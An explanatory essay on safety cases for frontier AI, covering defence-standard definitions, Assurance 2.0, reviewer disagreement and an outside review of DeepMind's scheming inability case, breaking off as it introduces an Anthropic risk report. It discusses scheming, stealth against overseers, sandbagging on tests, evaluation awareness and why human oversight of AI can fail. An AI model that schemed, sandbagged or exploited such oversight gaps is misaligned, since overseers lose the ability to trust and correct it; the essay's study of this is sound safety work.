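# Safety cases for AI systems and agreement on what the evidence shows

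## What is a safety case, and what does a reviewer agree to?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, military aircraft and self-driving cars. Since 2024, researchers, companies and government bodies have tried to adapt the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

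*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that usually has three stages. The developer, the organisation that builds the system, writes the case. A reviewer inside or outside the developer judges whether the case supports its conclusion. The case then goes to whoever has the authority to release the system or hold it back. A decision-maker who cannot check the technical work relies heavily on the reviewer's verdict and has to hope that a second competent reviewer would have reached the same one. How likely that is depends partly on what a reviewer's "yes" covers, which can be several different things.

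### Compelling, comprehensible and valid

AI researchers usually borrow their definition of a safety case from British military procurement. The Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-056, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), requires a contractor to produce a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for one application in one environment. The standard's list of definitions does not include the three adjectives, so readers have to infer their meaning from the surrounding clauses.

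"Compelling" concerns the strength of the evidence. The contractor must provide objective evidence where practicable, and the evidence must be diverse, so that an error in one test does not invalidate the whole argument. The contractor's engineers must also work in a way that could turn up counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system fails its safety requirements. An earlier issue of the standard, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), tied the amount and quality of evidence to the potential risk, the complexity of the system and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. Frontier AI would plausibly rate high on all three. The computer scientist John Rushby sets a stricter test in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017). He requires a compelling argument to be indefeasible, which means roughly that no remaining doubt (a "defeater") would overturn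 it.

A safety case is comprehensible if someone other than its author can follow and check it. The contractor must record the assumptions, data, judgements and calculations behind each risk estimate so that someone else can reconstruct it. The ministry prefers a single safety case where possible, because splitting one up can add complexity, but warns that a single case may grow too large to follow. Under the ministry's online guidance for its project teams, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the person who approves the report gets a concise summary, while a regulator gets far more of the technical detail.

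"Valid" seems to cover two requirements. First, the 2007 issue requires an argument demonstrating that the evidence is sufficient to show that the system is safe, so good test results alone do not qualify. Second, the case must still be true of the system as it now stands. Contractors have to review and update the case after every relevant change, and the military aviation regulation *RA1205* covers whether crews are operating the aircraft safely as well as whether it is safe to operate. This second requirement is demanding for AI because developers frequently retrain their models and connect them to new tools. Buhl and colleagues suggest building in a margin. In their example, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tooling, plus some further training, and writes a new case once the system has passed that margin.

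### Claims, evidence and warrants

A small invented example shows the parts. A developer has built a coding assistant called Heron and wants to sell it to the public. The main worry is that somebody with no hacking skills could use Heron to break into a company's network. The developer's top-level claim is that selling Heron does not create an unacceptable risk of such break-ins. Two lower claims support it:

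- Heron gives a novice little practical help with a break-in.
- The developer's monitoring team will spot and close most accounts that keep trying.

To test the claim about practical help, people without security training made 200 attempts, with Heron's help, to break into practice copies of small-company networks. The developer recorded 200 failures. To test the claim about monitoring, the developer planted 50 misbehaving accounts, and its team caught 46 within a day.

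The reason why the 200 failures support the claim above them is called a warrant. Here the warrant is that the practice networks are about as hard to break into as real ones, and that the testers tried as hard and as cleverly as real attackers would. The word comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose model of inductive argument also appears in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). A warrant is easy to leave out because it feels obvious to the author. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found an example in a published template for arguing that an AI system cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. In the template, the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. A reviewer who doubts such a claim has no stated reasoning to dispute.

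Heron's developer makes an inability argument, which claims that the system is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm. The argument is also inductive, since it extrapolates from 200 attempts to all the attempts that customers might make. ASEMS ranks inductive arguments below deductive ones, whose conclusion is already implicit in the evidence, and above those that depend on expert testimony or on custom and practice. A frontier AI case will mostly have to rely on the lower two of these three kinds.

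Safety engineers often draw these structures as diagrams. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and a group of its users published a common standard for it in 2011. In a GSN diagram, each claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, and a "strategy" box explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals. The evidence goes in circles at the bottom, called "solutions", and context and assumptions go at the side. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the British consultancy Adelard developed, has three main kinds of node, and the argument node between a claim and its support is the natural place for the warrant. The ministry's teams may use GSN or a related diagram, the claim tree, in any safety case, according to ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*. A diagram can make a missing warrant easier to spot, but the writer still has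 to supply it. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, complained in 2009 about consultants' GSN charts that were yards long. He also thought that a top goal reading "acceptably safe" tempted authors to assume what they had to show.

### From nuclear power to frontier AI

According to Feakins and colleagues, British regulators first formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965. Accidents did much to spread them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* traces the idea to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Before safety cases, assurance in many industries had meant following design rules, and critics came to think that a company could follow every rule without examining whether its own plant was safe. Safety cases made the company responsible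 for that examination. The method later spread to defence, aerospace and autonomous vehicles. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, that such evidence is hard to get, and that critics say they create false assurance. Most practitioners still consider them effective.

Researchers began applying safety cases to frontier AI in 2024, when Clymer and colleagues proposed a framework for arguing that an AI system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular deployment. Buhl and colleagues then argued for using safety cases in company decisions and regulation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, began a programme of safety case "sketches" for models more advanced than any that existed at the time. Its researchers judged in 2024 that inability arguments, which hold that a model lacks the capabilities to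 cause a given harm, were enough for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, but they expected later models to need other kinds of argument. They also warned that researchers disagreed strongly about how likely severe risks were and which safety methods worked, and they saw this as a reason to start writing the arguments down.

In 2024, AISI cited two developers with plans for safety cases. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its sketch of policies for a future tier of more dangerous models, and Google DeepMind had made one of its levels of protection a safety case checked by a team trying to break the safeguards. Feakins and colleagues name the same two companies in 2026. These plans are part of safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing risk, whereas a safety case concerns one system. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also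 a company-wide document. It describes how OpenAI assesses and mitigates systemic risks from models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. Anthropic now also publishes risk reports, in which it argues how much risk its models pose. These reports serve the same purpose as safety cases, although they aren't called that.

Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases lost their focus on design when they were adapted for AI. Aircraft engineers call an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, with tests as one step among many. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers tend to call a system safe because they could not find anything wrong with it at release. If they are right, a reviewer of an AI case has a harder job than a reviewer of an engine, because the case depends much more on what the final tests can show.

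### Four questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who signs off Heron's case has answered four questions, whether or not anybody put them separately:

1. What did the testers observe?
2. What does that observation support?
3. How large is the remaining risk?
4. Is that risk acceptable?

The ministry's standard already separates some of these. Contractors first estimate the severity and likelihood of accidents, then separately evaluate the risks against criteria agreed in advance. But only an "accountable person", somebody with the power to make executive decisions about safety, can judge that a risk is tolerable, so a contractor can fully assess a risk without having the authority to accept it.

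Two reviewers, Novak and Bell, can agree on any three of the four questions and disagree on the fourth. For example, they might disagree about the observation itself. In one of the 200 attempts, a tester got an employee's password but ran out of time before using it. The developer recorded this as a failure. Novak accepts that record, but Bell counts the attempt as a break-in. They still agree that the test shows Heron is little help to novices, they put the remaining risk at the same level, and both would release Heron.

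Now suppose they agree on all 200 failures, but Bell rejects the warrant because the testers had two hours per attempt, while a real attacker could take weeks. She also suspects that Heron recognised that it was being tested and held back, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. She therefore thinks the failures support very little. She still reaches the same figure as Novak, about a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a serious break-in, because she trusts the monitoring team more and expects few novices to try. They agree on the figure and that it is acceptable, but if the developer cut the monitoring team, Bell would have to withdraw her approval and Novak might not.

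Novak and Bell can also accept the observation and the warrant but disagree about the size of the risk. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance *p* of success, the probability of 200 straight failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. This falls below 5 percent only when *p* exceeds about 1.5 percent. The test is therefore strong evidence against success rates above that level but much weaker evidence about lower rates, where a reviewer has to use judgement. Novak expects ten serious attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, or roughly 1 in 1,000 per year. Bell expects a hundred attempts at 1 in 5,000 each, or about 1 in 50 per year. Both still approve the release if they would tolerate an annual risk of 1 in 20 for a harm of this size.

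Finally, they may agree on everything up to and including the 1 in 1,000 figure but differ on whether to accept that risk. Novak accepts it because programmers gain a great deal from Heron. Bell rejects it because the companies that would suffer the break-ins gain nothing from Heron and never consented to the risk. Running another 200 attempts would not resolve this disagreement.

The questions are not fully independent in practice. A reviewer who rejects a warrant will usually raise her estimate of the risk too, and Bell reached Novak's figure only because a second line of defence made up the difference. Keeping the questions separate is still useful because it shows what kind of work might end a dispute. The tester's notes could settle the disagreement about the password, and longer attempts could settle part of the disagreement about the warrant. Testing can fall far short of establishing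 the size of a risk. Buhl and colleagues, for illustration, define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. No feasible number of trials like Heron's could directly show that a risk is below that threshold, so a reviewer would have to rely almost entirely on the argument.

### Agreeing with the conclusion and agreeing with the case

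Bell could believe that Heron is safe and still refuse to sign. She may know of similar assistants that have been on sale for years without trouble, which gives her a reason to believe the top-level claim. But that reason appears nowhere in the developer's case, and she may think the case fails to establish the claim. Novak might be in the opposite position. He might find that every step meets the standard he has to apply, yet remain uneasy for reasons he can't express in a way the developer could answer.

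The defence standard used to treat being safe and being shown to be safe as the same thing. In the 2007 issue, "safe" meant that somebody had demonstrated the reduction of risk to an acceptable or tolerable level, so a system without a demonstration could not count as safe. The 2023 issue defines it as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, which a system might have without anybody having shown it. The burden of proof has not changed, though. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly otherwise. A reviewer who rejects a case on that basis has found that the developer failed to show the system is safe, not that the system is dangerous.

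According to ASEMS, one purpose of a safety case is to set out evidence and arguments so that people can reach agreement on the claim that a system is tolerably safe. But signing the summary report does not commit a person to believing that claim. Someone who "agrees" the report says that it fairly represents the current situation, as far as they know. Someone who "endorses" it says that it meets policy, procedure and good practice. Someone who "authorises" it says that it may be issued and accepts responsibility for it. Everyone may sign a report that finds the system not safe enough, which the guidance treats as a valid outcome. The duty holder, the official legally answerable for the system's safe operation, then decides whether to use it anyway.

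## Can a well-built argument compel a reviewer to accept its conclusion?

Bell could refuse to sign Heron's safety case even if she believed its conclusion. Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, who both work on the assurance of safety-critical computer systems, have designed a way of writing safety cases that would give her fewer grounds to refuse. They set it out in a manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020). Anyone who accepts all the premises of a finished case written this way must also accept its conclusion, much as with a mathematical proof. But a reviewer can still reject a premise, and she would find plenty to object to in the premises of a frontier AI case.

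### How Assurance 2.0 works

Bloomfield and Rushby start from the usual tree of claims, arguments and evidence but allow only five kinds of step. An author may make a vague claim precise, replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another, split a claim into parts, calculate a claim from other claims, or attach evidence. Each step should be deductive, meaning that the claim above must be true if the claims below it are true.

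Heron's case does not meet this standard. Both of its lower claims, about novices and about monitoring, could be true while the top-level claim is false, because with enough customers a little help and a few missed accounts could still add up to many break-ins. To close the gap, the developer has to add a "side-claim", which turns the warrant into a statement that somebody can check. Here it might be that too few novices will try for the remaining break-ins to reach an unacceptable level. The step then has this form:

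(side-claim and lower claims) → claim above

Novak and Bell disagreed about exactly this, the number of serious attempts to expect, and the original case never mentioned it.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) brings in evidence in two stages, first as a claim about what somebody measured and then as the more useful claim that the author wants to draw from it. The paper gives an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force examined planes returning from missions and found 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The sample contained only planes that had made it back, so the figures showed where a plane could take damage and survive, rather than that the fuselage needed more armour. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes. In Heron's case, the measured claim is that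 200 assisted attempts failed, and the useful claim is that Heron gives novices little help. Moving from the first to the second requires side-claims that spell out the original warrant, and another that Heron did not hold back.

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Bloomfield and Rushby allow only five kinds of step in an argument, so software can check validity almost mechanically. It checks that the argument is connected, that it has a single top-level claim, and that every branch ends in evidence or a labelled assumption. Software cannot check soundness, because that depends on what the claims mean. Their tool treats every step as sound until a person objects to it.

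A person objects by attaching a defeater. If Bell points out that the testers had only two hours per attempt, she raises an "undercutting" defeater, because she attacks the support for a claim. If she finds an untrained customer who used Heron to break into a real network, she has a "rebutting" defeater, because this is evidence that the claim is false. Either way, the claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to AI, and adds that any probabilities attached to those claims become meaningless until somebody resolves the doubt. The developer then investigates. If the defeater is wrong, it stays in the file as a comment for later readers. If it is right, the developer has to change the argument or the system, unless the flaw is so minor that everyone can accept it as a "residual doubt".

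For Bloomfield and Rushby, a false subclaim leaves the claim above it unsupported rather than false, because a better argument for that claim might succeed. To look for defeaters more aggressively, they suggest asking a separate team to write a counter-case. That team's job is easier than the developer's, because it needs only one strong defeater, while the developer has to answer all of them.

The developer can stop working on a safety case when it is indefeasible, meaning that its authors have looked hard enough to be confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, took this test from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, arguing that knowing a system to be safe would require omniscience. Developers may leave known doubts in place. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in the two-page summary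 *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, ask them to eliminate all but negligible risks from these doubts, and say that a "sentencing statement" may justify deployment.

Indefeasibility is a very demanding test, and it is hard to know when a case has passed it. According to the 2020 manifesto, a case is not indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody has thought of. Nobody can prove that a list of doubts is complete, so a reviewer has to judge whether the search was thorough enough and which of the surviving doubts are credible. Two competent reviewers could follow every rule of the method and still disagree about both.

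### Deductive and inductive arguments

Many safety cases are inductive, meaning that they aim to make their conclusion more probable rather than prove it. In Toulmin's model of argument, a qualifier such as "probably" can stand between the evidence and the conclusion, and safety engineers have often taken a similar approach. Rushby (2017) listed the usual reasons in lecture slides, which are that the world is uncertain and our knowledge of it is incomplete. A reviewer of an inductive case can accept every claim and every warrant and still say that the conclusion is not probable enough.

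Bloomfield and Rushby object that inductive steps can hide doubts. They argue that if the lower claims merely suggest the claim above, either the step is a fallacy or the case's author has left something out. They still accept an inductive step as a last resort, if the author labels it and takes special care with it.

Their remedy may be too easy to apply. An author can make any step deductive by adding a side-claim that if the lower claims are true, the upper one is too. For cases still under construction, Bloomfield and Rushby even suggest a placeholder, "something missing here", with no evidence behind it. Adding that placeholder makes the step valid but leaves it as doubtful as before.

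In the inductive version of Heron's case, Novak and Bell disagree about how strongly 200 failures support the claim that Heron gives little help. The deductive version moves the uncertainty from the inference to a premise, so they disagree instead about whether the practice networks were as hard to break into as real ones. This is still an improvement, because Bell can now name the premise she rejects and the developer can look for evidence about it. But she is under no more pressure to accept the conclusion.

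Bloomfield and Rushby more or less accept this. They describe their premises as "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain, so the conclusion is also only reasonable or plausible. Small doubts also add up in a long argument. A reviewer who is 99 percent sure of each of 20 premises may be only 80 percent sure that all of them are true (or about 82 percent, if the premises are independent). The two schools are therefore closer than their vocabulary suggests, because both give the reviewer a conclusion that is probable to some degree. They differ mainly in where they direct the reviewer to look for weaknesses.

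### Does more structure improve judgement?

Reviewers would benefit from being able to calculate how much confidence a whole case deserves, and researchers have proposed many ways to do this. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for putting a probability on a safety argument. Five used Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of related claims, five used Dempster-Shafer theory or a similar way of combining evidence, and two used other approaches. Graydon and Holloway altered the proposers' own worked examples and found that all 12 methods could give implausible results.

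Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods combined two tasks, checking whether the reasoning was sound and measuring confidence in it. They propose to settle soundness first and to calculate confidence only for cases that pass. Their own calculation, though, multiplied the confidence in all the premises at the bottom of the tree, so an author could raise the result by removing a branch along with its evidence. They argued that a reviewer would catch this, because the steps above the missing branch would no longer be deductive. But in a note added in August 2025, they stopped recommending this calculation for general use and pointed to newer methods that account for why the lower claims support the claim above them.

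Another approach counts doubts instead of using probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to write confidence as two numbers, the doubts (or "defeaters") resolved and the doubts found. A case with 45 of its 50 defeaters resolved scores 45|50. The score does not show how much confidence resolving each defeater should add, and it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the "calculus of confidence" a research topic and says that in many situations people will probably just judge that the doubts no longer matter much.

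These findings are about arithmetic, so writing out side-claims and looking for defeaters could still help people to think. Bloomfield and Rushby expect it to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes, which is an obvious hazard for people whose job is to build a case for something. But this was more a hope than a finding. In 2020 they listed counter-cases among the parts of the method that still needed evaluating, and said they planned to assess the approach partly along lines Graydon had suggested. In 2024 they wrote that the practical handling of defeaters also needed more evaluation.

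### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case in their paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, deployed inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. It is an inability argument, so DeepMind did not have to show that the model's goals were good. The argument rests on two capabilities. "Stealth" is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and "situational awareness" is a model's knowledge of what it is and what setting it is in, together with the ability to use that knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby remark on their web page for Assurance 2.0 that DeepMind organised the paper as a safety case but followed no specific method. Even so, the argument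 has a very clean form. Let

- H = the model could cause severe harm by scheming
- S = the model has stealth at the level of the most capable humans
- A = the model has at least basic situational awareness

Then the argument runs:

1. H → (S and A)
2. not S, or not A
3. Therefore, not H

This argument is valid. If H were true, the model would have both S and A, by premise 1. But by premise 2 it lacks at least one of them, so H is false. A reviewer therefore can't accept both premises and remain unconvinced. If she thinks that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused severe harm by scheming, she has to reject at least one premise.

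The argument's form also lets DeepMind reach its conclusion from either a lack of stealth or a lack of situational awareness. If the tests of one proved worthless, the conclusion would still follow from a lack of the other.

How strongly a reviewer must accept the conclusion depends on how sure she is of the premises. If she is 95 percent sure of premise 1 and 90 percent sure of premise 2, then to be consistent she must be at least 85 percent sure of the conclusion. That leaves up to a 15 percent chance that the model can do severe harm, and many people would refuse to deploy it at that level of risk.

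S and A also have to mean the same thing in both premises. Premise 1 is about the stealth and awareness a model would need in real use. DeepMind supports premise 2 with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, on which the model did poorly. If the results show only that the model lacks these abilities on the tests, they support premise 2 only if S and A mean something different there than in premise 1, and the conclusion no longer follows.

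### What the outside reviewers objected to

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026) is an outside review of the case using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each worked on it for about a day a week over three months, roughly four person-months in all. They read the case separately and noted their doubts, then examined its scope and logic, modelled the deployed system, mapped ways the system could lead to harm, weighed the test evidence and wrote counter-cases. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intended meaning of the top-level claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end.

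The reviewers first had to decide what "severe harm" meant, since the safety case did not define it. In a separate paper, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues thought a developer making a safety claim should say what the claim covers. They drew on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale for rating risks, and settled on a threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

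The reviewers attacked premise 1 mainly for relying on human oversight. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight of employees has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. The diagram of the safety case cites "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. In one counter-case, they argue that the analogy is weak because AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more than anyone has time to read, and because many copies of a model can share the same flaw. The people overseeing them get tired, face deadlines and come to trust the system. DeepMind also had not said who would review the model's work or who could shut it down.

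Barrett and colleagues also looked for historical cases of severe harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost it over 460 million dollars. In both cases, a single bad change got through ordinary controls without anyone needing to hide it.

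They had a different objection to the part of premise 1 about situational awareness. A model might not need to work out its circumstances, because its operators may supply the relevant facts in its instructions, its memory or the files it can read. DeepMind cited expert consensus that some situational awareness is necessary for severe harm. One of the two papers it cited for this, by Ngo and colleagues, also discusses ways AI systems can go wrong that don't require such awareness.

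This objection shows how the logical form helps. Barrett and colleagues criticised DeepMind for using an "or" in premise 2, which the guidance they followed discourages, and recommended showing that the model lacks both abilities. But if premise 1 is true, showing that the model lacks one of them is enough. The reviewers' complaint is really about premise 1, because they think a model with only one of the abilities might still do severe harm. If so, premise 1 should read H → (S or A), and DeepMind would have to rule out both. If a model could do severe harm with neither, because its surroundings make up for what it lacks, ruling out both would not be enough.

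The reviewers questioned whether the tests supporting premise 2 measured the right thing. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness followed one pattern, where the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a setting, so Barrett and colleagues counted about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. In one of the other three, which measured covert influence on people's decisions, current models swayed the decision undetected 35 to 56 percent of the time. Nearly all the tests examined the model by itself, but the deployed system would include tools, memory, monitors and human supervisors. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which DeepMind had acknowledged but not ruled out.

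They then rated how well the evidence supported each claim, on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The bottom row matters most because premise 1 concerns deployment. DeepMind had moderately good evidence for a narrow version of premise 2, but its conclusion required the broad version.

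The reviewers considered giving likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. They decided against it because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and because the tests overlapped, so the reviewers could not treat the results as independent. More precise arithmetic also would not have resolved the main disagreement, which was over whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results carried over to deployment. The two team members who weighed the evidence said that the exercise made them examine it from several angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful.

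Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases. One collects the objections to the tests, and another collects the objections to human oversight. In the third, they argue that testing a product can never justify deployment without assurance about the company too, including how it controls changes to the model, who has the power to stop a release and whether it has a healthy safety culture. This third counter-case seems to be mostly about whether the premises will stay true. If both premises are true of the deployed system, the conclusion follows however badly the company is run. But a later version of the model might have abilities that the tested one lacked, which would undermine premise 2, and a company under commercial pressure might relax its oversight, which would undermine premise 1.

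The reviewers conclude that DeepMind stated its conclusion more strongly than it had justified, but they do not claim that severe harm would have occurred.

### How strong are the objections?

Knight Capital is a poor counter-example by the reviewers' own standard, because its loss of 460 million dollars is less than half of their 1 billion dollar threshold and they report no deaths or injuries. CrowdStrike is a better one, since Barrett and colleagues put the losses at 2 billion dollars or more in the UK alone. However, the headline of the news report they cite gives an upper estimate of "up to £2.3bn".

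Both were also accidents, and whether that matters depends on which claim the reviewers were testing. In its diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", without mentioning scheming. Barrett and colleagues understood that DeepMind had worded the claim broadly on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. In the same diagram, DeepMind also stated that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If the CrowdStrike outage caused losses as large as reported, it is a direct counter-example to that statement, because oversight that misses honest mistakes has still failed.

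The text of DeepMind's paper is mostly about scheming, and an accident is weaker evidence for that narrower claim. Companies make enormous numbers of software changes, and occasionally one causes a disaster by chance. A scheming model would have to cause the disaster on purpose, by finding a change that does great damage and getting it past review. Causing a disaster deliberately might be easier than causing one by accident, because the model can choose where to strike, but it might be harder if reviewers look more closely at changes from an AI. The accidents show that ordinary controls can let a catastrophic change through, but they provide little evidence about how much stealth a model would need to exploit that weakness deliberately.

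The reviewers' third case, which they mention in an appendix, may be their best. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale announced a loss of about 4.9 billion euros on positions that one of its traders had concealed. The loss was far above the threshold, and the concealment was deliberate. Barrett and colleagues say the case did not involve stealth at the level of the most capable humans. DeepMind could reply that its argument already includes an exception for rare skilled people, and that a trader who deceives a major bank's controls on this scale is one of them. This disagreement can't be resolved without a definition of "top human-level stealth".

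The definition of severe harm causes a similar problem. Barrett and colleagues probably set a lower threshold than DeepMind had in mind, since a company or an economy can lose a billion dollars without causing what most people would call significant harm to humanity. With a lower threshold, more events count as severe harm, so it is easier to find one that involved little stealth. Some of the disagreement over premise 1 may therefore be about the meaning of H. DeepMind is largely responsible for that, because it made a claim about severe harm without defining it.

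In the counter-case about testing, the reviewers say that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can establish this by testing a system from the outside. Aviation uses the same figure, requiring that catastrophic failures occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this through testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Aircraft makers don't need such tests because they have good reasons to trust the design before testing begins. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby expect developers to have a "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, and they leave the special problems of AI to other papers.

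No developer of a frontier model has that kind of understanding. The reviewers are probably right that tests like DeepMind's cannot meet the aviation standard, but even a much better inability case for a current model would fail it. A decision-maker therefore learns little from this case's failure. Barrett and colleagues partly concede this when they say the gaps reflect the state of the field. Their ratings of moderate and weak support are more informative, because a better set of tests could have earned higher ones.

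The reviewers also applied the standard for a deployment decision, though they said they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or had meant it as exploratory research. DeepMind had limited the case to Gemini 2.5 Pro and immediate successors within four months, so it had lapsed by the time the review was published. The review is therefore more useful as a test of the method than as an assessment of a model in current use.

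Barrett and colleagues' trial of Assurance 2.0 has limits. The team includes Bloomfield, who helped create the method, and it set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. That aim is a sensible way to offset a developer's bias, but the team's satisfaction with the method is weak evidence that others would find it as useful.

Before the structured work began, each member of the team read the safety case and wrote down any doubts. Together, the lists contained many of the concerns that the team later developed, and the participants could already see that the case was incomplete. Those with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance found more problems. When the team returned to the lists at the end, they also found a few significant points that the structured work had not developed, such as that DeepMind had treated scheming as an ability that a model either has or lacks,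 when a model might have it in part. The comparison between the first reading and the structured work is not clean, because the team had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before that reading. Still, much of the benefit probably came from having knowledgeable people read the case critically, and the structure mostly helped them to organise and sharpen what they had noticed.

Barrett and colleagues describe their paper as a first response and suggest that other reviews could involve several exchanges with the developer. They list about 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted in its own paper. DeepMind had said that AI agents act faster than people, that oversight of AI might be weaker than oversight of employees, that its tests might be too specific, and that its comparisons with human performance were few and noisy. It considered these limitations important but still expected the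 case to hold for the near future. Barrett and colleagues assumed that DeepMind had accepted the remaining risks, but pointed out that it had neither estimated them nor explained why they were acceptable. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the ten defeaters remain unresolved and leave the top-level claim unsupported.

On those ten points, DeepMind and its reviewers agree about what the doubts are and which claims they affect. They disagree about whether the doubts are serious enough to change the decision, and the test of indefeasibility depends on that judgement. The structure of the argument shows where they disagree but does not resolve the disagreement. DeepMind could reduce the disagreement by testing the model together with its tools and memory, and by describing in detail who would oversee it and how. If the results were good, the reviewers might raise some of their ratings from weak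 to moderate. They would then have to use their own judgement to decide whether moderate support is enough for a claim about severe harm, because the logic of the argument does not determine how much support is enough.

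## Why can two careful reviewers read the same evidence differently?

DeepMind and its outside reviewers could disagree about how much the same doubts mattered without either side reasoning badly. Two people who handle probabilities perfectly can reach very different estimates of the risk from the same test result, because each combines it with their own judgement of how likely a fault was beforehand and how good the test is at finding one.

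### One clean audit and two estimates

Suppose Heron's developer worries that the assistant has a hidden fault, such as a tendency to plant security holes in customers' code. An audit team looks for the fault and finds nothing. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 20 percent becomes odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4:

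odds of a fault after the audit = odds before the audit × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the probability of a clean audit if Heron has the fault, divided by the probability of a clean audit if it doesn't. Let *d* be the detection rate, the chance that the audit team would find a fault that is really there. A faulty Heron then passes with probability 1 − *d*. If the team never raises a false alarm, a sound Heron always passes, so the likelihood ratio is simply 1 − *d*. For a reviewer with a prior of *p*, meaning the probability of a fault before the audit, the remaining probability is

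*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

| Prior | Audit finds 90% of faults | Audit finds 50% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11% |

Suppose an audit finds no fault in an AI system. Before the audit, Novak put the chance of a fault at 1 percent and Bell put it at 20 percent. Novak thinks the audit team would find 90 percent of faults, while Bell thinks it would find half. They accept the same result and use the same formula to update their estimates, but Bell's final estimate is about 11 percent, roughly 110 times Novak's.

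Bell's prior odds are 1 to 4 and Novak's are 1 to 99, a factor of about 25. Bell's likelihood ratio is 0.5 and Novak's is 0.1, a factor of 5. Multiplied together, these differences put their final odds apart by a factor of about 124. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, about two-thirds of that gap comes from their priors and one-third from how much they trust the audit.

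The disagreement does not split this cleanly in percentage points, because how much a good audit changes an estimate depends on the prior. Bell's estimate would fall by almost nine points if she adopted Novak's opinion of the audit team, while his would rise by less than half a point if he adopted hers. A reviewer with a low prior can therefore think poorly of an audit and still accept the developer's conclusion.

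### The audit of Claude Mythos Preview

Something similar happened with Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic used heavily for its own research and offered to a small set of customers. The report is about whether the model might, without being asked, sabotage safety research, plant backdoors in code or take other actions that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

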